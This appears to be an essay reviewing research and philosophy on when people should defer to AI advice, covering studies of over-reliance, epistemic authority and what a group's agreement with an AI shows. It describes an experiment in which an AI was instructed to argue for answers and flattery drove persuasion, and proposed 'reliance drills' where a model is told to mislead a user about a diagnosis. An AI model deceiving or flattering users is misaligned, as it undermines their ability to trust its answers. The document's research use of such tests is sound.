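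Under the checking rule, few answers from a very accurate AI are worth checking. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the two-minute check from the earlier example is worthwhile only when an error would lose the user more than 125 minutes. A sensible user would accept most answers unchecked and check only when an error would be serious or she had some reason to expect one. She might expect one on minor visual details in little-known films, but only if she knows that language models learn mostly from text and are weak on such details. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" disappears to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

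### Persuasive reasons

Saved effort can't be the whole explanation. Jones and colleagues also compared conversations with the AI to a bare statement of its answer. The conversations were substantially more persuasive, even though discussing a question for up to five minutes takes more effort than reading a statement. The researchers had instructed the AI to argue for a particular answer, which an ordinary assistant would not usually do. Arguing for the true answer made the AI more persuasive only when participants had been confident in their first answer. Flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion.

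Someone who finds a wrong argument convincing has misjudged it, but she isn't deferring to the AI, and she might have made the same mistake with a textbook. She over-trusts the AI if she takes its word for a step she can't follow, or treats a fluent explanation as a sign that the AI is reliable.

A convincing explanation is good evidence for an answer only if wrong answers rarely come with one. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and readers find 95% of its explanations for right answers convincing. If they also find 90% of its explanations for wrong answers convincing, a convincing explanation raises the chance that the answer is right only from 80% to about 81%. If they find just 30% of the explanations for wrong answers convincing, a convincing explanation raises that chance to about 93%. A reader who assumes the figure is 30% when it is really 90% will trust convincingly explained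 answers too much, even if she knows the AI's overall accuracy exactly.

Bansal and colleagues had found signs that explanations make people agree with wrong answers. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether this happens even when people know something important that the AI doesn't. Their 752 participants played hiring managers. For each candidate, they made a decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision, first or final, but did not learn which were correct.

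In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both had ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted more than either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this rating. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendations, while others also saw brief or extensive reasoning.

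| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra information for participants | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

All three groups agreed with the AI less once they had information the AI lacked, and all became more accurate. But participants who saw the AI's reasoning reduced their agreement less, and their accuracy improved less. The reasoning contained no information about a candidate's personality, so the extra agreement was hard to justify, especially since the researchers had designed the task so that people with the personality rating would be more accurate than the AI.

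Saving effort is an unlikely explanation, because participants had already made their own decision and the reasoning gave them more to read. The extensive version presented three lines of argument and the brief version only the first, yet both had about the same effect on agreement. People may have responded more to the presence of reasoning than to its content. Lai and Tan's random highlighting also raised agreement, but Chen and colleagues did not test meaningless reasoning, so this explanation remains a guess.

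Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning caused over-trust, but they measured agreement and didn't ask participants how accurate they thought the AI was after reading the reasoning. A participant might have rated the AI no higher but found its case for a candidate's experience so vivid that she gave too little weight to personality. The smaller gains may also make the harm look larger than it was. Reasoning had modestly improved accuracy in the first 20 rounds, when relying on the AI was useful, so participants who saw it started from a higher level and had less to gain.

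### Showing the evidence

An AI can also show people the material behind its answer, so they can judge the answer themselves. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared evidence with explanations in a fact-checking task. In the study, 208 crowd workers each assessed eight claims. For each claim, they saw a language model's verdict on whether it was true and the model's certainty as a percentage. Some of the verdicts were wrong. The workers could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on, and chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read explanations of the verdicts, another read explanations of the model's uncertainty, and a third had no explanations.

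Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether they had an explanation or not. Participants given an explanation used the documents less, but still turned to them if the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. This is a reasonable way to save effort if people can recognize bad explanations, but it doesn't protect them from a wrong explanation that seems as good as a right one.

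The effort of checking probably mattered here too. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people clicked on the sources behind a language model's answers only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own task, the documents opened in the same window, and people in early trials focused so much on them that they often ignored the AI. The researchers then set a five-minute limit per claim and, instead of asking whether the claim was true, asked whether to use the AI's verdict. Participants still preferred the documents.

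However, people can find the documents useful without using them to catch mistakes. Participants could also choose "do more research" whenever they were unsure, while a doctor or judge often has to decide. Participants who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. Doubts about the system could have led people to read the documents, or finding that the documents didn't support its answers could have led people to doubt it.

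## When deference is reasonable for someone who cannot check the answer

Source documents help only people who can understand them. A patient who asks an AI whether a spot on her scan is dangerous can't settle the question by reading radiology papers. Philosophers mostly agree that someone in her position should often accept an expert's word, but they disagree about what role her own reasons should then play and what justifies her in regarding someone as an expert.

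### Replacing one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends the most demanding answer, *preemption*, in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. On her account, someone is an authority for me if I judge, as carefully as I can, that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. The authority's belief then replaces my other reasons on the question instead of adding to them. I can still be aware of those reasons, just as a driver who stops at a red light still knows she is in a hurry, even though her hurry has no bearing on whether she should stop.

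Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, accepts that a GPS system can be an epistemic authority, though she thinks trust between people adds something a navigation system lacks.

Her main argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an adviser makes fewer mistakes than I do on some range of questions, and I have no other information about which ones it gets wrong. I could form my own view first and give the adviser's view some extra weight, so that I follow it in some of our disagreements. I would then make mistakes at the adviser's rate when I follow it and at my old rate when I don't, so I can match its record only by following it every time.

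### Weighing the authority's word

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that an expert's word is evidence, often very strong, to weigh with everything else a person knows. In one of her examples, a churchgoer regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. Under preemption, his word replaces everything she has learned about men and women, so she ought to believe him.

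Zagzebski had considered a similar case, in which a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. The patient can conclude that the doctor is not an authority, because she is surer that the dose is wrong than that the doctor is reliable. Lackey answers that the patient can see the advice is absurd only by weighing it against what she already knows, which preemption rules out. Preemption also offers no obvious way to choose between authorities who disagree.

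In her 2014 essay, Zagzebski allows that a believer may decide her church is no more likely than she is to be right about a particular teaching. This lets the believer reject absurd advice, but Zagzebski concedes much of Lackey's point by allowing it, because the believer has to examine the teaching before she knows whether to defer on it.

Lackey also replies to Raz that someone could always follow an authority because its word always outweighs her own reasons, without setting those reasons aside. Lackey adds that such a person would do better to follow the authority except when she knows it is wrong.

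### An AI that is right 90% of the time

Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a person is right on 70. Neither one's accuracy depends on whether the true answer is yes or no, and their errors are independent.

| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 63 |
| Only the AI right | 27 |
| Only the person right | 7 |
| Both wrong | 3 |

They disagree on 34 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of those, or 79%. They agree on 66 and are right on 63 of those, or 95%.

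Always following the AI gets her 90 right, and Raz is correct that following it only some of the time would do worse, as random deference did in the earlier example. But if she weighs the evidence correctly, she also follows the AI in every disagreement and gets the same 90 right. The AI's answer favours its side by 9 to 1 and hers favours the other side by 7 to 3, so together they favour the AI's side by about 3.9 to 1.

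The two policies lead her to the same answers but with different confidence. Preemption leaves her 90% sure whether or not her own judgment matched the AI's. Weighing leaves her 79% sure if they disagreed and 95% sure if they agreed. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) objects to preemption especially where the person and the authority already agree. Here, preemption would discard the support that her own judgment adds when she agrees with the AI.

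The difference between preemption and weighing the evidence matters when she can decline to answer. Arnon Keren, who accepts preemption, pointed out that a person can suspend judgment as well as believe or disbelieve. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses five, and declining scores nothing. Answering is worthwhile only if she is more than 83% sure. Under preemption she answers all 100 questions, gets 90 right and 10 wrong, and scores 90 − 50 = 40. If she weighs the evidence, she answers only the 66 on which she and the AI agree, gets 63 right and 3 wrong, and scores 63 − 15 = 48.

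Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too, and that a person who also follows it in doing so will still have the better record. That reply doesn't help here, because the AI hasn't seen the person's answer and can't know when the two disagree. Her own answer also helps her decide when to check. The two-minute check described earlier was worth making when the chance of error exceeded 8.3%. If she treated every AI answer as 90% likely to be right, she would check them all, but if she weighs each one against her own answer, she would check only the 34 disputed ones.

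### Shared errors and private information

In practice, a person and an AI often make some of the same mistakes. The table keeps the person's accuracy at 70% and the AI's at 90%, but varies how many of the AI's ten mistakes the person also makes.

| Share of the AI's mistakes that the person also makes | AI right when they agree | AI right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent errors) | 95% | 79% |
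| 75% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 87.5% | 100% |

In the middle row, her agreement with the AI doesn't change the chance that it is right, so preemption gives exactly the right confidence. In the last row, her agreement makes the AI slightly less likely to be right, because it errs only on questions she also gets wrong.

Following the AI is the better policy in every row. It is right on 20 more questions than she is, and that advantage comes entirely from questions on which they disagree. How sure she should be, however, depends on how accurate she is and how far her errors overlap with the AI's. Few people know either, so someone who knows only the AI's record may reasonably be 90% sure.

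Her accuracy may also vary from question to question. Suppose she feels certain on 20 of the 100 and is right on 19 of those, while the AI is right on 18. If she keeps her own answer on these 20 and follows the AI on the rest, she gets 91 right instead of 90. This is Lackey's policy of following the authority with exceptions. It helps only if she is more accurate than the AI on the questions where she feels certain. If she were right on 17 of the 20, her total would fall to 89.

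Information that the AI lacks can matter much more. Suppose an AI's reading of a scan makes a tumour nine times as likely as a harmless shadow. The doctor also has a scan from five years earlier, which the AI didn't see, and the shadow hasn't changed since then. If that history is 20 times as common with harmless shadows as with tumours, and the AI is no less accurate on such cases, the odds become 20 to 9 against a tumour. If she replaced her own reasons with the AI's verdict, she would be 90% sure of a tumour when the evidence supports about 31%. The hiring managers made a milder version of this mistake when they gave too little weight to a personality rating that the AI lacked.

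### Adopting an expert's probabilities

A more formal tradition asks when a person should adopt an expert's probabilities. An "expert" here can be anything whose probabilities deserve to guide hers, including the objective chances. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, give the name *Reflection* to a family of principles that includes one Gaifman published in 1988. For a single claim, Reflection requires:

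Pr(claim, given that the expert's probability for it is *x*) = *x*

A person can't always defer to an expert by adopting all of the expert's opinions, because experts may be unsure that they are the expert. Suppose a patient wants to defer to the best-informed doctor in a hospital. That doctor is Dr Lee, who is only 70% sure of being the best informed. Once the patient learns that Dr Lee is the best informed, she can't adopt all of Dr Lee's opinions, because she is certain of something that Dr Lee doubts.

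Hall, Elga and others proposed a repair called *New Reflection*, which tells the patient to adopt the opinions Dr Lee would have after learning the same fact. Dorst and colleagues show that this demands too little. For example, an "expert" might always give the true one of two equally likely possibilities a probability of only 20%. New Reflection permits deference to her, because she could work out the truth if she learned what her own opinions were. But anyone who let her choose which possibility to bet on would lose every time.

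Their own proposal is that a person defers to an expert if, for any decision, she would rather use the expert's probabilities than her own. They compare this to granting power of attorney, and prove that it is equivalent to a condition they call *Total Trust*. Applied to a single claim, it requires:

Pr(claim, given that the expert's probability for it is at least *t*) ≥ *t*

The words "at least" allow for modest experts. Suppose an expert gives 90% to one possibility whenever it is true and 80% to the other whenever that one is true. Her opinion reveals the answer, so the patient should be surer than she is. Total Trust allows this, but Reflection does not.

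The person who is right 70% of the time does not meet this standard with the 90% AI. Suppose the AI gives each of its answers a probability of 90%. If she and the AI disagree and their errors are independent, she should be only 79% sure that it is right. The earlier bet, which gains one point or loses five, is worth taking at 90% but not at 79%. She can therefore reasonably let the AI choose between yes and no, but she shouldn't let it make every decision that depends on the answer. Someone with no evidence of her own, who considered yes and no equally likely beforehand, could let it make all of them.

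Dorst and colleagues also describe *local deference*, which means deferring to someone on only some questions. For example, a person may defer to a weather forecaster about whether it will rain tomorrow but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

### Can an AI be an authority?

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange argues that some AI systems qualify as *artificial epistemic authorities*, an idea he draws partly from Rico Hauswald. These systems can be far more reliable than their users in a particular domain, and Lange holds that an authority doesn't need beliefs or an intention to communicate.

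He nevertheless rejects preemption for AI. When a system has been successful, users may assume it has already taken their reasons into account. Its errors may be harder to notice than a person's because the system may not hesitate or show doubt. And a doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict has no other reasoning to replace it.

Lange's alternative is to defer by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

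- The question lies outside the domain in which the AI has been validated.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

This is close to preemption with exceptions, though he presents it as a version of weighing. Outside the four situations, the rule's instruction is the same whether or not the user agreed with the AI. The rule is also hard for a layperson to apply, because they may not know what the AI considered or where anyone has tested it.

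Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini deny in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that AI systems can have genuine expertise. According to a summary from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich, they allow AI only a weak kind of authority in certain contexts. If the patient only wants the right answer, this dispute matters less to her than knowing how often the AI is right on cases like hers.

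### How a layperson can judge an AI

The philosopher John Hardwig called a layperson's reliance on experts blind, because she doesn't have their reasons for what they believe. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) replied that she can still have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons. He examined five kinds of evidence that could help her choose between two experts who disagree.

One kind of evidence is how the experts argue. Someone who cannot assess their premises can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor signs of expertise, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses have both. These signs are even less reliable with language models, which can write fluently for either side. Lackey suggests judging advisers partly by how clearly they explain and how well they listen, but a model could do both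 well and still be wrong.

Someone who cannot check an answer can also ask other experts, including other AI systems. Their agreement helps only if they might have caught the first expert's mistake, and models trained on similar text may miss it too.

Credentials are another kind of evidence, which Goldman treats as other experts' word that someone has mastered a field. An AI's nearest equivalents are exam scores, regulatory approval and a hospital's own tests. A human lawyer's exam results suggest abilities that the exam didn't test directly, because people who pass tend to have them. A perfect LSAT score doesn't justify the same assumption about a model. A hospital's test of a model on its own patients is better evidence of how the model will perform for a patient there.

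Whether deference is reasonable also depends on the source's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Lange suggests that AI systems operate without social or economic pressures, but the companies that build and sell them do face those pressures, so a buyer has reason to prefer accuracy figures from somebody else.

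Goldman thinks the best evidence may be a track record. Someone who can't judge an answer when it is given can still learn a source's track record, because many answers become easy to check later. Few people today could say whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Similarly, a biopsy can show whether an AI read a scan correctly. If a patient can't follow the results, she can rely on doctors whose record she has reason to trust. But some answers are never checked this way, and success on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

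She also needs the right statistic, which is how often the answers a model gives are wrong, rather than how often it guesses when it doesn't know. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other ten. A second answers 50 correctly, guesses wrongly on five and declines the remaining 45. The first guesses every time it doesn't know and the second only 10% of the time, but about 90% of the answers each model gives are right. The guessing rate measures how often a model will admit that it doesn't know, so she can't use it to decide how far to believe an answer.

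### Judging deference by the evidence held beforehand

Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard applies here too. Whether a person was right to defer depends on the evidence she had beforehand, not on how the advice turned out. In the worked example, she had the same good reason to follow the AI in all 34 disagreements, including the seven where it was wrong. The doctor who signs a diagnosis because the software looks professional has deferred badly, even if the patient does have a tumour.

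The radiologists who saw ten correct suggestions in a row had fairly good evidence that the product was accurate. A product with 70% accuracy, which is how this one performed afterwards, would get ten in a row right about 3% of the time. Their initial trust was therefore reasonable. Whether it remained reasonable depends on what they could see in the later images.

A person can be right to follow the AI and still over-trust it. If she is 99% sure of its answer after a disagreement, when her evidence supports only 79%, she has chosen the better answer but may skip a check she should make.

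The test also needs a limit, or people could excuse any deference by knowing as little as possible. A doctor who defers to an AI before a dangerous operation may be making the best choice given what she knows, but if she could have looked up the AI's error rate in a minute, she was wrong not to. The rule for when to check an answer also applies to when to look up this kind of information.

Vouching for an answer as an expert takes more than good reason to believe it. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She knows this only from a competent colleague, who didn't give her the test results or the reasoning. Matilda is entitled to believe the diagnosis, but Lackey argues that she shouldn't assert it as the patient's specialist, because she couldn't answer his questions. A doctor who passes on an AI's unexplained diagnosis as her own is in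 the same position, however good the AI's record is.

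## What a group's agreement with an AI shows

A hospital that worries about one doctor relaying an AI's diagnosis might ask ten doctors to review it. If all ten endorse it, each may have read the scan and reached the diagnosis herself. They may have been unable to read the scan and sensibly deferred to a tool with a good record, or deferred to a tool they knew little about because they over-trusted it. The AI may have persuaded them with a good or bad argument. Or the doctors and the AI may have made the same mistake separately, because both learned from the same mislabelled images.

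The ten signatures look the same in every case, so unanimity alone doesn't show whether the diagnosis is right or whether the doctors over-trust the software. The patient mostly wants to know the first, while the hospital wants to know both.

### What unanimity is worth

Reviewers' agreement with an AI's answer is evidence that the answer is right only if they would have been less likely to agree with a wrong one. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and compare ten people who check its answers independently with ten who nearly always copy them.

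| | Ten checkers | Ten copiers |
|---|---|---|
| Each endorses a right answer | 80% | 95% |
| Each endorses a wrong answer | 30% | 95% |
| All ten endorse a right answer | 0.8¹⁰ = 10.7% | 0.95¹⁰ = 59.9% |
| All ten endorse a wrong answer | 0.3¹⁰ = 0.0006% | 0.95¹⁰ = 59.9% |
| Unanimity favours the answer's truth by | about 18,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Chance that the answer is right, given unanimity | 99.998% | 70% |

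When all the checkers agree, the answer is almost certainly right, but agreement among the copiers adds no evidence, so the chance that the answer is right stays at 70%.

An outsider may not know whether a group is made up of copiers or checkers. Copiers endorse an answer unanimously about 60% of the time and checkers only 7.5% of the time (70% of 10.7%), so unanimity is about eight times as likely in a group of copiers. The difference is smaller on easier questions. If each checker endorses a right answer 98% of the time, the checkers are unanimous 57% of the time, and unanimity hardly helps to tell the groups apart.

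On the harder questions, a little dissent can make an answer more credible. Suppose the outsider initially thinks the two kinds of group are equally likely.

| Members who endorse the answer | Chance that they are copiers | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 89% | 73% |
| 9 of 10 | 63% | 81% |
| 8 of 10 | 26% | 92% |
| 7 of 10 | 7% | 96% |

Copiers rarely dissent, so each dissenting vote makes it more likely that the members are checking, and endorsements from people who check are much stronger evidence. Eventually, though, more dissent lowers the chance that the answer is right, which falls back to 85% with six endorsements.

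The figure of 18,000 to 1 also holds only if the checkers make their mistakes independently. Suppose that one in ten of the AI's wrong answers looks as good to every checker as a right answer, perhaps because they all had the same training. Unanimity then favours the answer by only about 10 to 1. Adding another 90 checkers with the same training would not improve on that, because they would all find the same wrong answers convincing.

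### Non-discriminating reflectors

The copiers in this example are what Goldman calls *non-discriminating reflectors*, people who are just as likely to repeat an authority's opinion when it is false as when it is true. Goldman's main example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but someone who has already heard him learns nothing more from hearing them.

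The argument uses a ratio of probabilities. If X and Y both believe a claim, their two beliefs together favour its truth by

[Pr(X believes it, if true) ÷ Pr(X believes it, if false)] × [Pr(Y believes it, if X does and it is true) ÷ Pr(Y believes it, if X does and it is false)]

The first bracket measures how much evidence X's belief provides on its own. If Y is a non-discriminating reflector of X, the second bracket equals 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. This is true even of someone who repeats only 40% of the guru's opinions, provided she picks them without regard to whether they are true.

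Goldman describes two ways Y's agreement can add evidence. Y may reach the belief by a separate route, as a doctor does when she reads the scan before seeing the AI's diagnosis. Or Y may start from X's reasons, think of objections X never considered, and find that the reasons hold up. A doctor who tests an AI's explanation this way could have caught a mistake, so her agreement is some evidence for the answer even though the AI led her to it.

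Even if all ten reviewers copied the AI, that does not necessarily mean any of them over-trusted it. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time, each does best to side with the AI in every disagreement, as calculated earlier. All ten will then endorse everything the AI says without over-trusting it. A manager would be wrong, however, to treat their endorsements as ten independent confirmations.

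The manager has also wasted what the ten people knew. If their errors are independent and they vote before seeing the AI's answer, the majority will be right about 90% of the time (with ties settled by a coin toss), which is as accurate as the AI. If the majority's errors are also independent of the AI's, an answer they agree on is about 99% likely to be right. Although it was reasonable for each member to defer to the AI, the group lost this second opinion because they all did.

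Some philosophers reject Goldman's principle. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that it is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason for care is that people choose whom to follow. If ten hospitals each tested an AI on their own patients before letting doctors rely on it, the fact that all ten now follow it is good evidence that it is accurate. That could justify raising the 70%, but it would not help anyone identify which of the AI's answers are wrong.

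### Groups advised by an AI

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups with individuals. The 326 crowd workers read profiles of real defendants from Florida and predicted whether each had reoffended within two years. Everyone also saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that several American states have used. Of the workers, 93 decided alone and 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three, which had to reach a consensus in a chat room. Each person or group judged six defendants from a pool of 30, and COMPAS was right about 57% of that pool.

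| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with COMPAS | 60% | 73% |
| Agreed when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Right in the end | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups agreed with the AI significantly more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were not significantly more accurate. Their agreement was therefore very weak evidence that the AI was right. They agreed with right predictions only 1.12 times as often as with wrong ones, so a group's agreement would have raised the estimated chance that a prediction was right from 57% to about 59%. An individual's agreement would have raised it to about 61%.

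The way groups settle disagreements may explain most of the difference between groups and people working alone, though Chiang and colleagues describe the groups as over-reliant. If group members were as inclined to agree with COMPAS as people working alone, trios went with the majority, and pairs who disagreed let COMPAS decide, the groups would have agreed with it 77% of the time when it was right and 65% when it was wrong, very close to the actual rates. This rough calculation treats members' opinions as independent, but the chat logs contain examples of the behaviour it assumes, such as one participant writing, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

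Letting the AI break a tie is reasonable if it is even slightly better than a coin toss, and participants had seen COMPAS get five of eight practice cases right. So the groups may have agreed with it more often without any member trusting it more. Some other groups opened the discussion with its prediction, some cited it to support a view they had already argued for, and some never mentioned it. The researchers didn't ask for private answers about these defendants, so nobody can tell how many members changed their minds.

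In a further analysis, groups whose members had differed more in how they judged defendants beforehand relied on the AI less but were no more accurate. So these differences reduced agreement with the AI without helping the groups judge when to agree.

The same team did collect private answers in a later experiment, reported in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). In it, 350 people in 120 groups made similar predictions with a different AI. Each member answered alone, saw the AI's prediction, discussed the case and answered again, and the majority answer became the group's decision. In most groups a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, joined the discussion as a devil's advocate, arguing against either the AI's prediction or the members' initial majority view. In some groups it posted three challenges at the start of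 the discussion, and in others it replied to members throughout.

Of the four versions of the devil's advocate, only the one that argued against the AI and kept replying made groups significantly more accurate than groups without one. The gain was small, about 0.14 standard deviations, and because four versions were tested, a result this close to the usual threshold (p = 0.047) could easily be chance. No version significantly changed how often groups followed wrong predictions. The researchers had trained the AI on data that left out Black defendants with few previous offences, and it was right on only 37.5% of such cases. The improvement came mainly from the other cases, where the AI was more accurate and groups had less need of a warning.

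Like a non-discriminating reflector, a devil's advocate that objects to every prediction responds the same way whether the AI is right or wrong, so its objection is no evidence that the AI is wrong. It can help only by making group members look again. Members of the most accurate groups did talk for longer, but they rated their own performance lowest. A hospital that chose a procedure by asking doctors how well it worked might therefore drop the most accurate one.

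### Panels of several AIs

People can also consult several AIs, and must then decide how much weight to give the AIs' agreement. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions, before and after seeing advice from one, three or five AIs. They predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the other person again. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right in 70% of the cases, and its advice came with a short explanation written by GPT-4o.

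Three AIs were better than one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on incomes was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on dating was 68% with three and 64% with one. Five AIs gave no significant improvement over one on any task.

People switched to the AI majority's answer far more often when all three AIs agreed than when they split two to one. The table shows how often people switched when that answer differed from their own.

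| Task | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split, majority right | Split, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

Paying more attention to a unanimous panel was sensible, since unanimous panels were more accurate than the participants. But participants switched to unanimous wrong answers about as readily as to unanimous right ones, and slightly more readily on two tasks. A manager who already knew the AIs were unanimous would therefore have learned little from hearing that a person had switched to their answer. Each participant saw few unanimous mistakes, so the exact figures are uncertain.

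In the panels of five, one dissenting AI cut switching from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating. Tsuchiya and Baba say people respond to consensus partly out of conformity and partly because they treat the majority as evidence. Participants' comments support both explanations. One felt obliged to go along with the majority, while another explicitly reasoned by majority vote.

They also cite, as evidence of social pressure, that accuracy did not keep rising with the number of AIs, as it should if people were simply counting votes. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because all the AIs had learned from the same 500 cases and probably shared many errors. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%, but with shared errors, two more votes may have added little. A second study also counts against social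 pressure as the main cause. When the researchers gave three AIs human faces, names and a conversational style, 88 new participants followed them no more often than others had followed the plain versions.

### A model of how unchecked use could spread

Members of a large organisation may influence one another for months without meeting to decide anything. No experiment described here has followed such a process, but *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates one with a computer model of 400 workers. At each of 100 steps, every worker solves a problem alone, accepts an AI's answer unchecked, or uses the AI and checks its answer. Workers learn how good the AI is from the results, and learn more when they check.

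In one version, simulated workers also learn from their neighbours' experiences with the AI. Their opinions of it grow more alike, but the amount of wrong advice they accept stays about the same. So sharing experience can lead them to agree about an AI without trusting it any more on average. The exception is when workers copy one another's opinions directly and the best-connected workers have unusual ones. For example, cautious workers at the centre of the network make the others more cautious.

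In another version, workers are more inclined to accept answers unchecked when they see their neighbours do so. As Biswas strengthens this influence, the share of decisions in which workers check the AI falls from 29% to 0.2%. Making checking visible instead can reverse this decline. With a poor AI and hard tasks, it raises the rate from 4% to 100%, whereas making checks easier raises it only to 12%.

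These results depend on what Biswas built into the model. It adds a bonus for accepting unchecked answers that grows with the number of neighbours who do so, so it is unsurprising that acceptance spreads. The remedy adds a similar bonus for checking that is more than three times as strong. The simulation shows that social influence of this kind would be enough to make checking collapse. Biswas acknowledges that it would take a field experiment to find out how strong the influence is in a real office and whether visible checking would outweigh it.

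### Tests that separate the explanations

One way to find out why ten reviewers endorsed an answer is to change what they see and watch how they respond, because the possible explanations, in idealised form, predict different results.

| Why members endorse the AI's answer | Their private answer before the advice | If the AI gives the opposite answer, without reasons | On similar questions later, without the AI |
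|---|---|---|---|
| Their own sound reasoning | Already the same | They keep their answer | Mostly right |
| An error they share with the AI | Already the same | They keep their answer | They repeat the error |
| A good argument from the AI | Different or unsure | They mostly ignore it | Better than before |
| A bad argument from the AI | Different or unsure | They mostly ignore it | Wrong wherever the argument misleads |
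| Deference, reasonable or not | Different or unsure | They follow it | No better than before |

Private answers are the easiest of these to collect. If all ten doctors wrote "tumour" before seeing the AI's diagnosis, the diagnosis can't have caused their agreement on this scan. The doctors must also not see one another's answers, or one may defer to the AI and the other nine may defer to her. As with the switch rates described earlier, giving a first answer may make people more stubborn, and people who have used an AI for months may have picked up its habits. Ten doctors who agree privately can also all be wrong, since the same training can lead them to misread a scan in the same way.

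Withholding the advice from some reviewers at random avoids the problem of stubbornness. Comparing the two groups shows how much of the agreement is due to the advice, but not which reviewers it influenced. The comparison also doesn't distinguish between doctors who were persuaded by an excellent argument from the AI and those who copied its answer.

Randomly reversing the AI's advice for some reviewers can distinguish those two doctors. If reviewers follow a reversed answer that comes without reasons, they are deferring. If they follow it only when the AI also argues for it, the argument probably persuaded them, though some may treat the mere presence of an argument as a sign of reliability, which is also a kind of deference. Reversed advice could harm patients, so a hospital would have to use old cases and tell the doctors afterwards.

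Planting errors in an AI's output tests whether group members notice its mistakes during their ordinary work. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose that organisations run such *reliance drills* regularly, much as companies send staff fake scam emails. In one example, they instruct a language model to mislead its user about a patient's heart sounds. The model names the wrong condition and gives a plausible reason, although it usually answers the same question correctly.

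A few planted errors can reveal a lot about one person. Someone who endorses 95% of wrong answers has a 77% chance of endorsing five in a row, while someone who endorses 30% has a 0.2% chance. But failing a drill of this kind doesn't prove over-trust. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem one would solve better alone, and a doctor can do that even if her reasoning is sound. She will miss some planted errors if she sensibly leaves most of an accurate AI's answers unchecked. The drill still shows how many of the AI's mistakes she would miss, which the hospital may need to know. The hospital should also count the right answers she rejects, because someone who rejected every answer would pass every drill.

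Hunter and colleagues have not yet tested the drills. They recognise that drills could make staff anxious or too suspicious of good advice, or drive them to use other, unmonitored AI tools. They would let doctors suspend drills during emergencies, and would not run drills in some real systems, such as the command of nuclear weapons.

Having members apply their reasons to new cases without the AI is a better test than asking them for those reasons, because anyone can repeat an explanation that the AI has just given. Suppose ten doctors say that a jagged edge convinced them that a shadow was a tumour. The hospital can show them other scans for which it has biopsy results. Doctors who have understood a good reason will classify more of these scans correctly than before, while those who merely deferred to the AI will do no better. If harmless shadows have jagged edges just as often as tumours,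 the reason was bad, and doctors who accepted it will mistake jagged harmless shadows for tumours.

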